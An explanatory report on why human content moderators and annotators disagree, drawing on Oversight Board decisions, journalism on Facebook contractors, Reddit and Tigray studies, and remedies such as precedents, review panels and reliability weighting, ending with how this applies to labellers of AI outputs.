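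Meta's internal guidance sometimes suggests why reviewers misapplied a rule. In the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), two reviewers had removed a news outlet's post about a Taliban announcement on education for women and girls. Meta banned praise of the Taliban but allowed news reporting about it. The Board found that Meta's internal "Known Questions" document told reviewers to treat a post as praise if it "makes people think more positively about" a banned group. An accurate report of good news can easily have that effect. The Board wrote that it understood why both reviewers saw praise, but held that they should have applied the allowance for reporting. Meta said it didn't require the reviewers to document anything beyond how they classified the post, so nobody knows whether they had the guidance in mind.

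Recording reasons would take a reviewer more than an hour a day if she judges 400 posts and spends ten seconds explaining each decision. If she picks a reason from a menu after deciding, that reason may not be what led to her decision.

### Which mistakes reach the Board

The Board looks for cases that matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, so it has little reason to publish a decision about an ordinary post that reviewers handled well. Cases reach it through user appeals or referrals from Meta, and a user whose post Meta has already restored has little reason to appeal to the Board. The Board's opinion on the cross-check programme used figures for the whole programme, but its decisions on individual posts don't provide a similar sample for calculating how often reviewers disagree.

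This selection also affects the kind of mistake that the Board sees. Reviewers disagreed with each other about the Arabic carousel and one of the abortion posts, but they were unanimous about the other two abortion posts, the Knin cartoon, the Argentine poem and both bus videos. It would be wrong to conclude that unanimous error is more common than disagreement. In the earlier arithmetic on appeals, a wrongful removal survived with probability $2e - e^2$, where $e$ was each reviewer's chance of making the mistake. The chance that a harmless post comes down in the first place and then stays down is therefore

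$$e\,(2e - e^2) = e^2(2 - e).$$

This is 1.9% for a post that one reviewer in ten would misjudge and 89% for a post that nine in ten would misjudge, about 47 times as high. Appeals correct many mistakes on which reviewers are divided, so a disproportionate share of the cases left for the Board are ones that most reviewers would get wrong.

The reference decisions in these cases are also less independent than they seem. Meta reversed itself on the Knin cartoon, the abortion posts, the poem and the bus videos only after the Board had selected them. Its policy team may have examined these posts more carefully than usual, which would make the final decisions a better standard for judging the reviewers. It may instead have conceded because the cases were about to attract publicity, which would make the decisions a worse standard.

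Meta's internal audits could show how typical these mistakes are. In September 2024 the Board recommended that Meta publish its hate speech audit results in a form comparable across languages or regions. Meta first offered to share global accuracy data with the Board in confidence, then postponed the assessment while it changed how it enforces its rules. The Board was still waiting for the data in 2026, when it decided the case about lesbian relationships.

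## Why do trained reviewers with the same rules decide differently?

Meta could rarely tell the Oversight Board why its reviewers had made a mistake, so most evidence about causes comes from journalists, interviews and small labelling studies. Some disagreements occur because the rules have gaps or reviewers miss exceptions. Reviewers also differ in how strict they are, what they know and how much time they have.

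### Three kinds of noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. Level noise is a difference in how strict people are overall. Pattern noise is a difference in which cases people treat most harshly. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgement of the same case, perhaps because she is tired or has just seen something much worse.

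In this invented example, three reviewers apply the same rules to six posts.

| Post | Ana | Ben | Chidi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to burn down a named neighbour's house | remove | remove | remove |
| Slur in a joke between friends | remove | remove | keep |
| Post calling a politician "vermin" | remove | keep | keep |
| Song lyric about shooting a rival | remove | keep | keep |
| Offer to "swap" leftover painkillers | keep | keep | remove |
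| Holiday photo in a swimsuit | keep | keep | keep |
| **Posts removed** | **4** | **2** | **2** |

Ana removes everything that Ben removes and two more posts, so they differ only in their level of strictness. Ben and Chidi are equally strict, with two removals each, but they disagree about the slur and the painkillers, so they differ in pattern. Ana and Chidi disagree on four posts. Two of those disagreements are unavoidable because Ana removes two more posts than Chidi, and the other two come from pattern. Across the three pairs there are eight disagreements, four of each kind. A manager could make Ana's decisions match Ben's by telling her to be more lenient, but no change in strictness would make Ben and Chidi agree.

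A single round of decisions can't reveal occasion noise. Chidi may always be lenient about jokes, or he may have been in a hurry that morning. To find out, a researcher would have to show each reviewer the same posts again under the same guidance, after long enough for them to forget their first answers. Suppose one reviewer removes a given post with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$, and each viewing is independent. The chance that they disagree is

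$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] + (p-q)^2.$$

The part in square brackets is the average rate at which the two reviewers would contradict themselves on a second viewing. The last term is the stable difference between them. If two reviewers disagreed on 15% of posts and each contradicted herself on 6%, occasion noise would account for 6 of the 15 percentage points and stable differences for the other 9.

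The disagreement rates for Reddit moderators can't be split in this way without data on how often each moderator contradicts their own decisions. The Arab annotators in the study by Magdy and colleagues judged each Facebook post twice, but they answered a different question each time, so their answers don't show this. Logs of paid reviewers' decisions could also mislead, because changes caused by new instructions can look like occasion noise. In PBS NewsHour's *Facebook moderators battle hate speech and violence*, Casey Newton, the journalist who reported on Facebook's contractors, said moderators had told him about instructions to take a post down, then leave it up, and then, hours later, take it down again.

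Level noise is easier to measure, and a platform could do it without having anyone judge a post twice. At the Phoenix site that Newton described, posts reached reviewers in no particular order. If the order was close to random, each reviewer in a language queue got a similar mix of posts over a week. If a reviewer makes 1,500 decisions in a week and removes 10% of the posts, chance would rarely move that rate by more than about 1.5 percentage points, so a colleague who removed 14% that week would stand out.

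### Seconds per decision and accuracy targets

One Phoenix reviewer, whom Newton calls Miguel, spent less than 30 seconds on each item and judged up to 400 a day. Newton told PBS NewsHour that the goal was about 15 seconds for an image and 30 for a video. At that pace, a reviewer who watched at normal speed would see at most a quarter of a two-minute video like the Knin cartoon.

Miguel had reasons to hurry, even though 400 decisions at 30 seconds each take three hours and 20 minutes, which seems to leave time for a longer look at difficult posts. Managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s, and it took time to ask a "subject matter expert", a slightly better-paid contractor with more knowledge of the policies. Reviewers who don't ask may each resolve the same doubt differently. The same reviewer might also ask about a post early in a shift and guess about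 a similar one when she is behind.

Facebook set the site an accuracy target of 95%, but the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. Its score was about 92% when Newton published his article in February 2019. A site in Tampa, Florida, with 800 moderators regularly missed a target of 98%, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, which summarised Newton's later reporting.

"Accuracy" here meant agreement with auditors. Each week another Cognizant employee checked 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions, and Facebook staff reviewed some of those checks. Miguel's score also fell if he correctly removed a post but chose the wrong rule as the reason, so a score of 92% doesn't mean auditors would have reversed 8% of his decisions. Miguel called the number fake, because if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision counted as correct.

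The weekly samples were also too small to rank reviewers reliably. Suppose auditors would agree with exactly 95% of a reviewer's decisions if they checked them all. If they check a random 55 each week, she misses the target when they mark three or more as wrong, which would happen in about 52% of weeks. A reviewer with a true rate of 92% would still reach the target in about 17% of weeks. Newton reported that reviewers could lose their jobs over a handful of errors a week.

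A reviewer in that position has good reason to decide as she expects the auditor would, even when she reads the rule differently. That could make reviewers agree more often, but also make it more likely that they are all wrong.

Newton's account of these pressures relies on interviews with a dozen current and former Cognizant employees. Some also described panic attacks and said colleagues smoked cannabis on breaks to cope with what they saw. Some of this probably affected their decisions, but the interviews don't measure how much. A direct test would be to have similar reviewers judge the same posts at different speeds and compare how often they disagree.

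### Dialects and the Tigray study

Reviewers who supposedly speak the same language may not understand the same posts. An industry practitioner quoted in *Think Outside the Data* (2025) said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Companies try to match posts with suitable reviewers, but they often fail because software is poor at identifying less widely used languages.

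*Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) scored sentences by how far they depart from Standard Arabic and found that the score predicts how well annotators agree. The researchers had expected strongly dialectal sentences to be harder to label, especially for people who don't speak the dialect. But such sentences may also contain more slang and sarcasm, which even native speakers could disagree about. Giving the same sentences to speakers and non-speakers of the dialect would help separate these explanations.

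The most detailed evidence on language and local knowledge comes from a study of posts about the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Nuredin Ali and colleagues at the Distributed AI Research Institute worked with seven people, including journalists, activists and a former moderator, who labelled posts from X using a codebook based on the platform's own policies. The group was fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English and labelled 340 posts over four months, according to allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*, reports that they had three weeks of training and no time limit on their decisions, and that the researchers kept the workload to about an hour a week.

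The seven experts initially disagreed on 71% of posts. A group of seven has more chances to disagree than a pair, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 13% and 23% for pairs of Reddit moderators. Suppose all seven judged each post as either harmful or harmless. If one dissented, two experts picked at random would disagree about that post 29% of the time, and if they split four to three, 57% of the time. The 71% could therefore mean that two experts disagreed on 20% to 41% of all posts, or more if they had several categories to choose from. Even 20% is close to the higher Reddit figure, and the experts were under no pressure to hurry.

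Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. One post in Amharic said "Clean the cockroaches". An annotator who had been in Tigray during the wartime communications blackout didn't recognise it as a call for genocide. Another, who lived abroad and had spent the war archiving hateful posts, recognised it quickly, knowing that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches. Both knew the language and the culture, but only one had seen how people were using the word online.

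The Tigrinya word *woyane* caused a similar problem. It means "revolutionary", but Eritreans use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a political party. During the war, the Ethiopian government and its allies used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the party. Ali (2026) points out in *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* that the choice of meaning can change the decision, because a platform may protect an ethnic group but not a party. Two reviewers could agree about the rule and still disagree about whom the post attacked. The annotators discovered the different meanings only when they discussed why their labels differed.

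After five meetings to discuss such posts, disagreement fell to 40%. This suggests that many of the initial disagreements did not come from fixed differences in values. It doesn't prove that the final labels were better, since in some cases one annotator persuaded the rest. The group still struggled to agree on whether some posts were dehumanising.

The researchers also interviewed 15 moderators who worked for a large platform through an outsourcing company. (Iyer describes them as former moderators and Ali as current ones.) They said the company hired people for their language skills, but staff shortages meant they often worked in languages or dialects they didn't know. The company tested applicants' cultural knowledge with questions about public figures and current events, which they could easily look up. A quality analyst said "we force them to understand policy", regardless of what the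 moderators might know themselves.

When moderators at this company disagreed, the majority decided. Interviewees objected that the largest ethnic group always won, whether or not it was right. According to the study, penalties for low accuracy scores also discouraged knowledgeable moderators from raising disagreements. If so, some of the consistency that a company measures comes from moderators who disagree but don't say so.

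A shared language and region isn't enough to produce agreement. Magdy and colleagues' Arab annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 when they applied Facebook's community standards and 0.37 when they gave their own opinions. Written rules seem to have helped, but the kappas exaggerate the difference, because annotators cleared 60% of posts under the standards and 71% in their own opinion. If each judgement was a simple yes or no, two annotators would have disagreed on about 23% of posts under Facebook's rules,

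$$(1-0.522) \times 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \approx 0.23,$$

and on about 26% when giving their own opinions. The rules reduced disagreement by only about three percentage points. Paid reviewers, with training and internal guidance, might have gained more from them.

### Senior moderators who reverse junior ones

Alipour and colleagues examined 11,587 pairs of actions in Reddit moderation logs in which one human moderator contradicted another. On average, the moderator who made the reversal had joined the team 51 days before the one they overruled (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days). The researchers describe this as a "hierarchy of competence", in which experts correct less experienced colleagues.

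Junior moderators probably overruled senior ones almost as often as the reverse. The moderator who made the reversal was more senior by an average of 51 days, but the width of the confidence interval for the 11,587 pairs implies a standard deviation of around 770 days, or just over two years, if Alipour and colleagues calculated the interval in the usual way. If the differences in seniority followed a bell curve, the more senior moderator made the reversal in about 53% of pairs.

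The logs also don't establish that the senior moderators were right. Alipour and colleagues treat the last action on a comment as the correct one, so whoever acts last is correct by definition. Rank could produce the same result, because a newcomer might well leave a founder's decision alone even if she thought it was wrong. In the years the logs cover, a Reddit moderator with full permissions could dismiss colleagues who had joined after her but not those who had joined before. Or senior moderators may handle more complaints from users, and so see more decisions that need reversing.

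Another result slightly supports the competence explanation. Alipour and colleagues asked Llama 70B, a language model, to judge disputed comments using each community's rules. Its decisions matched those of experienced moderators more often, even after allowing for how clear the text was. The effect was small, roughly the difference between matching 50% and 53% of the time, and a moderator who agrees with a language model isn't necessarily right. To separate competence from rank, researchers could hide both moderators' names and joining dates and ask a panel from the same community which decision better fits the rules.

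### Posts whose intent is hard to read

Alipour and colleagues suggest that trolling and brigading are so common among disputed comments because moderators have to judge a user's intent. A newcomer to a vegan forum might ask, "But where do you get your protein?" A moderator who has already seen the question ten times that day may take it as bait, while a colleague who has just logged on may take it as sincere. By contrast, a moderator can check a minimum comment length by counting.

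The explanation is plausible, but the counts don't test it well, because most disputes involve people correcting bots. A category may rank high because its keyword filters are crude, even if human moderators agree with each other about it.

A separate analysis looks at disputes between people. Alipour and colleagues trained a model to predict from a comment's text whether it finally stayed up, and scored each comment by how much the text helped:

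$$\log_2 \frac{\text{probability of the actual outcome, given the text}}{\text{probability of that outcome without the text}}.$$

If approval and removal are equally likely before the model processes a comment, the score is about 0.68 when the model then assigns the actual outcome an 80% chance, and about −0.74 when it assigns only 30%. Comments that human moderators disputed among themselves scored lower, across almost the whole range, than those they handled without a dispute. Comments on which people had overruled bots scored higher.

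Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputes between people involve intrinsically harder comments. But disagreement could also cause a low prediction score. If two moderators understand a comment perfectly but have opposite views of the rule, the outcome depends on which of them acts last, and no model could predict that from the text. Undisputed decisions involving bots also had low scores, so a decision can be hard to predict even when nobody has argued about it.

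### What better working conditions could change

An employer could remove some of these causes by allowing more time for long videos, no longer counting questions against a reviewer's output, and sending posts to people who speak the dialect. It could also try to keep its staff longer. Newton told PBS NewsHour that many of the moderators he spoke to lasted only about a year. If everyone stayed exactly a year and joined at an even rate, a quarter of the workforce would have less than three months' experience at any time. The Reddit data are only weak evidence that experience alone would make reviewers' decisions more consistent.

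One platform came close to these conditions. Roberts, Wood and Eadon (2023), in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, interviewed 19 members of the in-house moderation team at a mid-sized platform they call FanBase. Established moderators handled 500 user reports a week, a third of Miguel's weekly total, although a single report could concern a whole chat room. New staff had 60 days of training and support. They could ask colleagues for a second opinion in a dedicated channel, and needed one before deleting a very large chat room.

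The team still couldn't agree on what to do about false claims that the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen. One analyst thought he and his mostly left-leaning colleagues were being too gentle with right-wing chat rooms because they were afraid of seeming biased. They argued for an hour or two without reaching a real conclusion, and he thought they had ended up just warning some individual users. The team was partly inventing a policy, so the disagreement was only partly about how to apply the same rule. But they at least discussed it together, whereas at Phoenix, reviewers short of time might each have decided alone.

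The Tigray experts had time, spoke relevant languages and discussed posts repeatedly, but still disagreed on 40% of them. More time or better-matched dialects are unlikely to settle a dispute about how degrading a comparison must be to count as dehumanising. If the codebook leaves that open, two well-informed people can keep giving different answers until whoever writes the rule chooses one.

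## Which changes to rules and review reduce disagreement?

Showing people a platform's own written definition barely improved agreement in one experiment and accuracy in another. Discussion, binding precedents and extra reviewers have worked better in small studies and simulations, but they take more time, and some can make decisions more uniform without making them more correct.

### Written definitions

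In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 internet users to judge 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis in Europe. Twenty-five, chosen at random, saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was.

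Agreement was very low in both groups. Ross and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of raters. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition didn't consistently raise it. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 when some uncertainty is harmless.

The definition did change people's answers, as those who saw it wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% in the other group. They also gave the same answer to "is this hate speech?" and "should Twitter ban it?" in all but 18 of 500 cases, so they seem to have adopted the rule as their own view. Showing the definition probably increased raw disagreement about bans. The reported range of alpha, converted in the same way as the Arab annotators' kappas, implies that two people would disagree on 21% to 24%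 of tweets without the definition and 31% to 36% with it.

Twitter's rule banned direct attacks on people because of their race, religion and similar traits, but readers had to decide for themselves what counted as an attack. Ross and colleagues give the example of a claim that refugees "will live off our money", which is a generalisation and perhaps unfair, but not clearly hate speech. Lack of expertise can't fully explain the disagreement, because six researchers who knew the published definitions had an alpha of only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets. But a two-sentence rule is a weak test of written guidance, because it is much closer to "don't drive too fast" than to the lists of visible features that Willner wrote for Facebook.

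In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023), Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues tested a written policy for judging whether posts are political. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told them they were moderating a real website that had banned political content. One group simply answered "Is this political?" and the other applied Twitter's official policy. Each worker judged ten posts from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian disinformation campaign.

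With the policy, workers were right about 79% of the posts they labelled political, compared with 73% without it. But they found slightly fewer of the political posts, 67% instead of 69%. In a regression, the policy had no significant overall effect on whether a worker's decision was correct.

This may underestimate the policy's effect. Two of the researchers set the reference decisions using a definition from academic work on political communication instead of Twitter's policy, so a worker who applied the policy perfectly could still have been counted as wrong. The sample size is also unclear. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues report that they hired 627 people and excluded 190 who didn't consent, which leaves 437, but they give a final sample of 468.

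The two researchers improved much more than the workers did. They agreed on about 76% of the first tenth of the posts, met to resolve their differences, and then agreed on about 91% of the next tenth, with a kappa of 0.81. The second batch might have been easier, but the Tigray experts also agreed more after they discussed disputed posts.

### Precedents that decide the case

Courts in some countries settle unclear points of law by following earlier cases. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) adapts this idea to moderation. Suppose a Reddit user posts an invitation to join a game's chat server. Software finds the 15 past comments with the most similar text and shows an annotator what moderators did with each. She marks each comment as a precedent or not applicable, and the outcomes of the precedents determine the new decision. If moderators removed every comment she marks as a precedent,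 the invitation is removed too.

Chen and Zhang compared this with a version in which annotators saw a list of written rules. They recruited 35 Reddit users to judge comments from three communities, and 60 crowd workers to rate the toxicity of social media posts on a five-point scale. The reference decision was the moderators' actual decision for the Reddit comments and, for the toxicity ratings, the average rating from earlier raters with similar experience of online abuse.

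Precedents raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for r/Coronavirus, 16 for r/Games, and 17 and 19 for the two groups of toxicity raters. For r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict, the gain was only 3 points and not statistically significant. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that followed a similar procedure, gained 21 to 33 points for the other four groups.

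Simply seeing similar cases didn't produce these gains. After marking the precedents, annotators also gave their own verdict, which could differ from the precedents. In the four groups that had improved, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people who used the rules. People could apparently recognise which old cases resembled the new one, but then lost the benefit when they made up their own minds. (r/AmItheAsshole was again the exception, as annotators' own verdicts there beat the rules by 20 points.)

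Binding precedents have an advantage in this test because the old decisions and the reference decisions came from the same source. If r/Games moderators had wrongly removed every invitation to a chat server, an annotator who copied them would score as correct. Chen and Zhang didn't report how often two annotators agreed. Agreement probably rose, since everyone who judged a comment saw the same 15 old comments, but two annotators could still choose different precedents.

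The samples were small. The r/Coronavirus result comes from one batch of ten comments, with a target of three annotators for each method, so 23 points would be about seven judgements out of 30. The reviews were also slow compared with large-scale moderation. Each session of ten cases took 30 to 45 minutes including the instructions, or at least three minutes a case, while the reviewer whom Newton called Miguel had less than 30 seconds for each. A platform might therefore reserve precedents for posts that reviewers already find difficult.

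### Questions before the verdict

Facebook's standard review tool asked reviewers to decide whether a post broke the rules and then to give the reason. In a pilot called "information-first guided review", they answered a series of questions before deciding. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (2020), the final report of a two-year review by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax and the campaigner Laura Murphy, describes the pilot as successful. Reviewers found the new order more intuitive, and Facebook planned to adopt it for all suspected hate speech in North America.

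The published account gives no error rates, number of reviewers or comparison group, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped to ask reviewers about a post before asking for a verdict. The reasoning is plausible, though. When a woman posts a photo of a racist leaflet to shame whoever printed it, a reviewer sees the slur first. A reviewer who is asked for a verdict straight away may choose "remove" and then look for a rule that fits, whereas one who is first asked whether the caption condemns the slur has to read the caption.

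The choice of questions matters as much as their order. If a form asked "Does the post name an ethnic group?", reviewers would all answer "no" for the Knin cartoon, and would probably agree even more firmly on the wrong decision. If the platform saved the answers, it could at least see where a mistake had occurred. Meta repeatedly couldn't do this for the Oversight Board.

Facebook also ran a six-month pilot in which reviewers handled only a few types of violation. Their accuracy rose and they wrongly removed less content, though Facebook again published no figures. As a compromise, Facebook decided to assign reviewers groups of related policies, such as hate speech and bullying, to limit how much of one kind of disturbing material each person saw.

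The auditors also persuaded Facebook to drop its exception for humour in hate speech, which they thought reviewers applied inconsistently and too often. Facebook replaced it with a narrower exception for satire. The new definition mentions irony and exaggeration but also requires an "intent to expose or critique", so reviewers still have to judge what the author meant. Facebook also clarified its guidance on posts that condemn hate speech, and told Relman Colfax that wrongful removals fell as a result. But it was changing its guidance and tools at around the same time, so it would be hard to know which change helped without a controlled comparison.

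### When a majority helps

Platforms can also leave the rules alone and ask more people. If three reviewers each have probability $a$ of making the right decision, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a) = 3a^2 - 2a^3.$$

If three reviewers judge a post independently and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, as already worked out for Meta's labellers. If the post depends on an exception that most reviewers miss, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. With five such reviewers, that falls to 31.7%.

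The panel also reduces inconsistency in both cases, as the table shows by comparing two separate reviewers with two separate panels of three.

| Each reviewer is right | Panel of three is right | Two reviewers disagree | Two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 18% | 5.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 48% | 45.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 48% | 45.6% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 18% | 5.4% |

In the bottom row, panels almost always agree with each other but are almost always wrong. The Knin cartoon and two of the abortion posts were probably closer to this row than to the top row.

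An overall accuracy figure can hide this problem. Suppose 95% of posts are ordinary and each reviewer gets 90% of them right, while the other 5% depend on an exception and each reviewer gets 40% of them right. Panels would raise overall accuracy from 87.5% to 94.1%, but people who relied on the exception would get wrong decisions more often.

When Thebault-Spieker and colleagues tried majority voting, groups of three found only 36% to 41% of political posts, far fewer than individual workers did. Their results for a "one-yes" rule, which labels a post political if anyone in the group does, are doubtful. They report that one-yes groups found only 35% to 41% of political posts, but this rule should find at least as many as the average member does alone. They also report that groups with mixed political affiliations had more than twice the odds of being correct under this rule, but that finding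 comes from the same labels, so it is doubtful too.

### Sending only some posts to a panel

Even where a majority helps, having three people judge everything takes a lot of work. Venire, which Koshy and colleagues built for Reddit, is meant to find the comments where extra opinions are worth having. A language model trained on past decisions predicts how each moderator would vote on a new comment, and Venire uses these predictions to recommend some comments for a panel.

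In simulations, using panels for the comments most likely to divide the team did little to make the final decision match the majority view. If 52% of moderators would remove a comment, one moderator chosen at random matches the majority 52% of the time, and a panel of three does so 53% of the time.

The researchers did better by comparing the first moderator's decision with the predicted majority and sending the comment to a panel when the two differed. Suppose 80% of a large team would remove a comment, but the first moderator approves it. Two more moderators would both vote to remove it, overruling her, 64% of the time. If she had removed it, they would overrule her only 4% of the time, so there would be little reason to ask them.

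Koshy and colleagues tested this on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They counted a decision as consistent if it matched the majority of the five. Venire sent just over 30% of comments to a panel and was nearly as consistent as if it had sent them all. In a more realistic test, where 34 crowd workers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, Venire had to send about 60% of comments to a panel to get a similar result.

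In these simulations, a panel consisted of two moderators, plus a third only if the first two disagreed. Sending all of 1,000 comments to panels would therefore take 2,000 to 3,000 reviews. Using Venire would take 1,300 to 1,600 reviews if it sent 30% of the comments to a panel, and 1,600 to 2,200 if it sent 60%.

"Consistency" here means agreement with the majority of raters, so if most of them misread the rule, Venire would send the correct minority decisions to a panel that would probably reverse them. The raters in the second test weren't moderators either. Moderators also hoped that panels would reveal disagreements they could settle by changing the rule, a benefit the simulations leave out. Routing comments by predicted disagreement is a better way to find these disagreements than choosing comments at random, even though it does little to improve the decisions themselves.

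Six moderators then tried Venire on real comments from r/ChangeMyView. Five said its predictions influenced whether they started a panel. One said that if they felt unsure and its prediction seemed certain, they would probably go with the prediction. Moderators who do this will agree more often, but partly because they are all following the same software. In earlier interviews, a moderator also raised a concern about delay, since a decision that takes three days may come after everybody has stopped reading the post.

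### Weighting reviewers by reliability

A majority vote counts careful and careless reviewers equally. In 2020 Facebook described a system that weights them differently, called CLARA ("Confidence of Labels and Raters"). *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the company used the system to estimate how common violations were, assess reviewers, and reduce the number of reviews.

CLARA uses one or more reviewers' decisions on each post, and sometimes a score from a machine-learning model, to estimate how common violations are, how often each reviewer is right about violating and harmless posts separately, and the probability that each post breaks the rules. These estimates depend on one another, because judging a reviewer's reliability requires knowing the right answers. According to Facebook (2020), the system uses a statistical method called Gibbs sampling. Roughly, it starts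 with provisional labels, estimates each reviewer's reliability from them, uses that to revise the labels, and repeats these steps many times.

In an invented example, 10% of posts break the rules. Ana removes 90% of violating posts and wrongly removes 5% of harmless ones. If she removes a post, the probability that it breaks the rules is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 67\%.$$

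That isn't very certain, so CLARA would send the post for another review. Ben is less reliable than Ana. He removes 70% of violating posts and 20% of harmless ones. If he also removes this post, the probability rises to 88%, and if he keeps it, the probability falls to 43%. If Chidi, who is as reliable as Ana, reviewed the post instead and kept it, the probability would fall to 17%. A majority vote would count Ben's and Chidi's decisions equally. The platform chooses how close to 0 or 1 the probability must be before CLARA stops sending the post for review.

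Facebook reported that in practice this saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting. It illustrated the trade-off between accuracy and cost with simulated answers and mistakes, so that part of the evidence doesn't show how well CLARA handled real disputes about hate speech.

CLARA estimates the right answers largely from reviewers' decisions, so it can reproduce a misreading that most reviewers share. If nine reviewers in ten think that a ban on comparing people to animals covers only explicit comparisons, the system will probably label implicit ones harmless and lower the tenth reviewer's reliability score. A single score for each reviewer also doesn't account for what that person knows. The Tigray annotator who recognised "Clean the cockroaches" as a call for genocide deserved extra weight on that post, even if he was no better than his colleagues at judging nudity or spam.

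Facebook acknowledged that reviewers' mistakes often depend on the item's difficulty, and said it was working on a version of its system that accounted for this. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) later described another system, Theodon, which predicted true labels in public datasets 1% to 4% better than existing methods, on a measure that combines precision with the share of positive items found.

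### Copying one decision

A platform can remove inconsistency between identical posts by judging the content once and applying that decision to every copy. Meta does this with "Media Matching Service banks", which hold digital fingerprints of images that reviewers have identified. Software can then remove matching images automatically.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) gives an example of this risk. A reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. The cartoon turned the crest of Colombia's national police into a picture of three officers beating a person on the ground. In January 2022 Meta's software removed a copy that a user had posted as a comment 16 months earlier, during protests over a police killing. Only three people had viewed the comment, and nobody had reported it. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different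 rule, on violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

Users appealed against 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of the appeals (98%). The reviewers therefore agreed almost unanimously, and correctly, that the cartoon was acceptable, but it stayed in the bank. The successful appeals had alerted Meta's engineers around the time the user's copy was removed, but Meta still hadn't acted a month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case. Meta didn't let the Board publish the total number of removals.

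Applying one decision to every copy of an image makes the decisions consistent but doesn't change the average number of mistakes. If a reviewer has a 10% chance of getting an image wrong, reviewing 1,000 copies separately would produce about 100 mistakes. Reviewing one copy and applying that decision to the rest would produce no mistakes 90% of the time and 1,000 mistakes the other 10%. Binding precedents can also repeat a mistake across many cases, but the risk is smaller because an annotator can still decide that an old case doesn't apply.

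Meta says two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank like this one, though the Board's decision does not make clear whether two reviewers had agreed on the cartoon. Requiring a second reviewer would prevent most one-off mistakes, but few of the mistakes that most reviewers would make.

Appeals are a better safeguard if someone acts on them. If reviewers wrongly reversed 10% of correct removals, eight or more of the first ten appeals would succeed for fewer than one in two million correctly banked images. A platform could automatically suspend an image from the bank at that point, without waiting for the other 205 appeals.

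### Choosing a remedy

The evidence is uneven because researchers and platforms measured different things, and few of them measured both agreement and correctness.

| Remedy | Agreement between people | Match with a reference decision | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short written definition | No consistent gain | No significant gain | Cheap, but may change answers without uniting people |
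| Discussing disputed posts | Rose from 76% to 91% for two researchers | Not measured | Meetings, and pressure to conform |
| Binding precedents | Not reported | 16 to 23 points better in four of five groups | Minutes per case, and repeated old mistakes |
| Questions before the verdict | Not reported | Described as better, without figures | New tools and training |
| Panels for selected posts | Simulated decisions closer to the majority | Better only if most reviewers are right | 30% to 120% more reviews than single review |
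| Weighting by reliability | Not reported | Better if reviewers don't share mistakes | Up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting |
| Copying one decision | Complete for identical posts | No better than the original decision | One mistake affects every copy |

A platform could choose between these by giving the same few hundred posts to several reviewers, who judge them separately, and to the policy team. If most reviewers agree with the policy team, panels and reliability weights should work well. If most reviewers agree with each other but not with the policy team, more votes will make the decisions worse, and the platform needs to rewrite the guidance, add precedents or find reviewers with knowledge the others lack. If the policy team is divided as well, it has to decide what the rule means before anyone can measure whether reviewers are applying it correctly.

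## Does the moderation record carry over to people who label AI outputs?

Safety labellers face many of the same problems as moderators, including unclear exceptions, missing context and changing rules, though there is little published evidence on how often they agree with each other. The comparison is weaker for the effects of their decisions, because a moderator's decision settles one post, whereas a developer uses a label to shape how a model answers many other people.

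### One output, from prompt to label

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot for a short story in which a retired forger teaches his granddaughter to alter a prescription. The chatbot writes 900 words, mostly about the two characters, with three sentences in the middle on how the forger does it.

The developer sends the exchange to a contractor, where a labeller called Dana opens it. She sees the prompt and the story but is told to judge only the story. Her guideline allows crime in fiction but bans usable instructions for fraud, so she has to decide whether three sentences of dialogue meet that description. If she thinks they do, she marks the output unsafe, chooses a category such as fraud or drugs, and rates the severity from 1 to 3. Another labeller might agree that the story is unsafe but choose a different category or severity, so the agreement rate depends on which of these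 answers the researchers compare.

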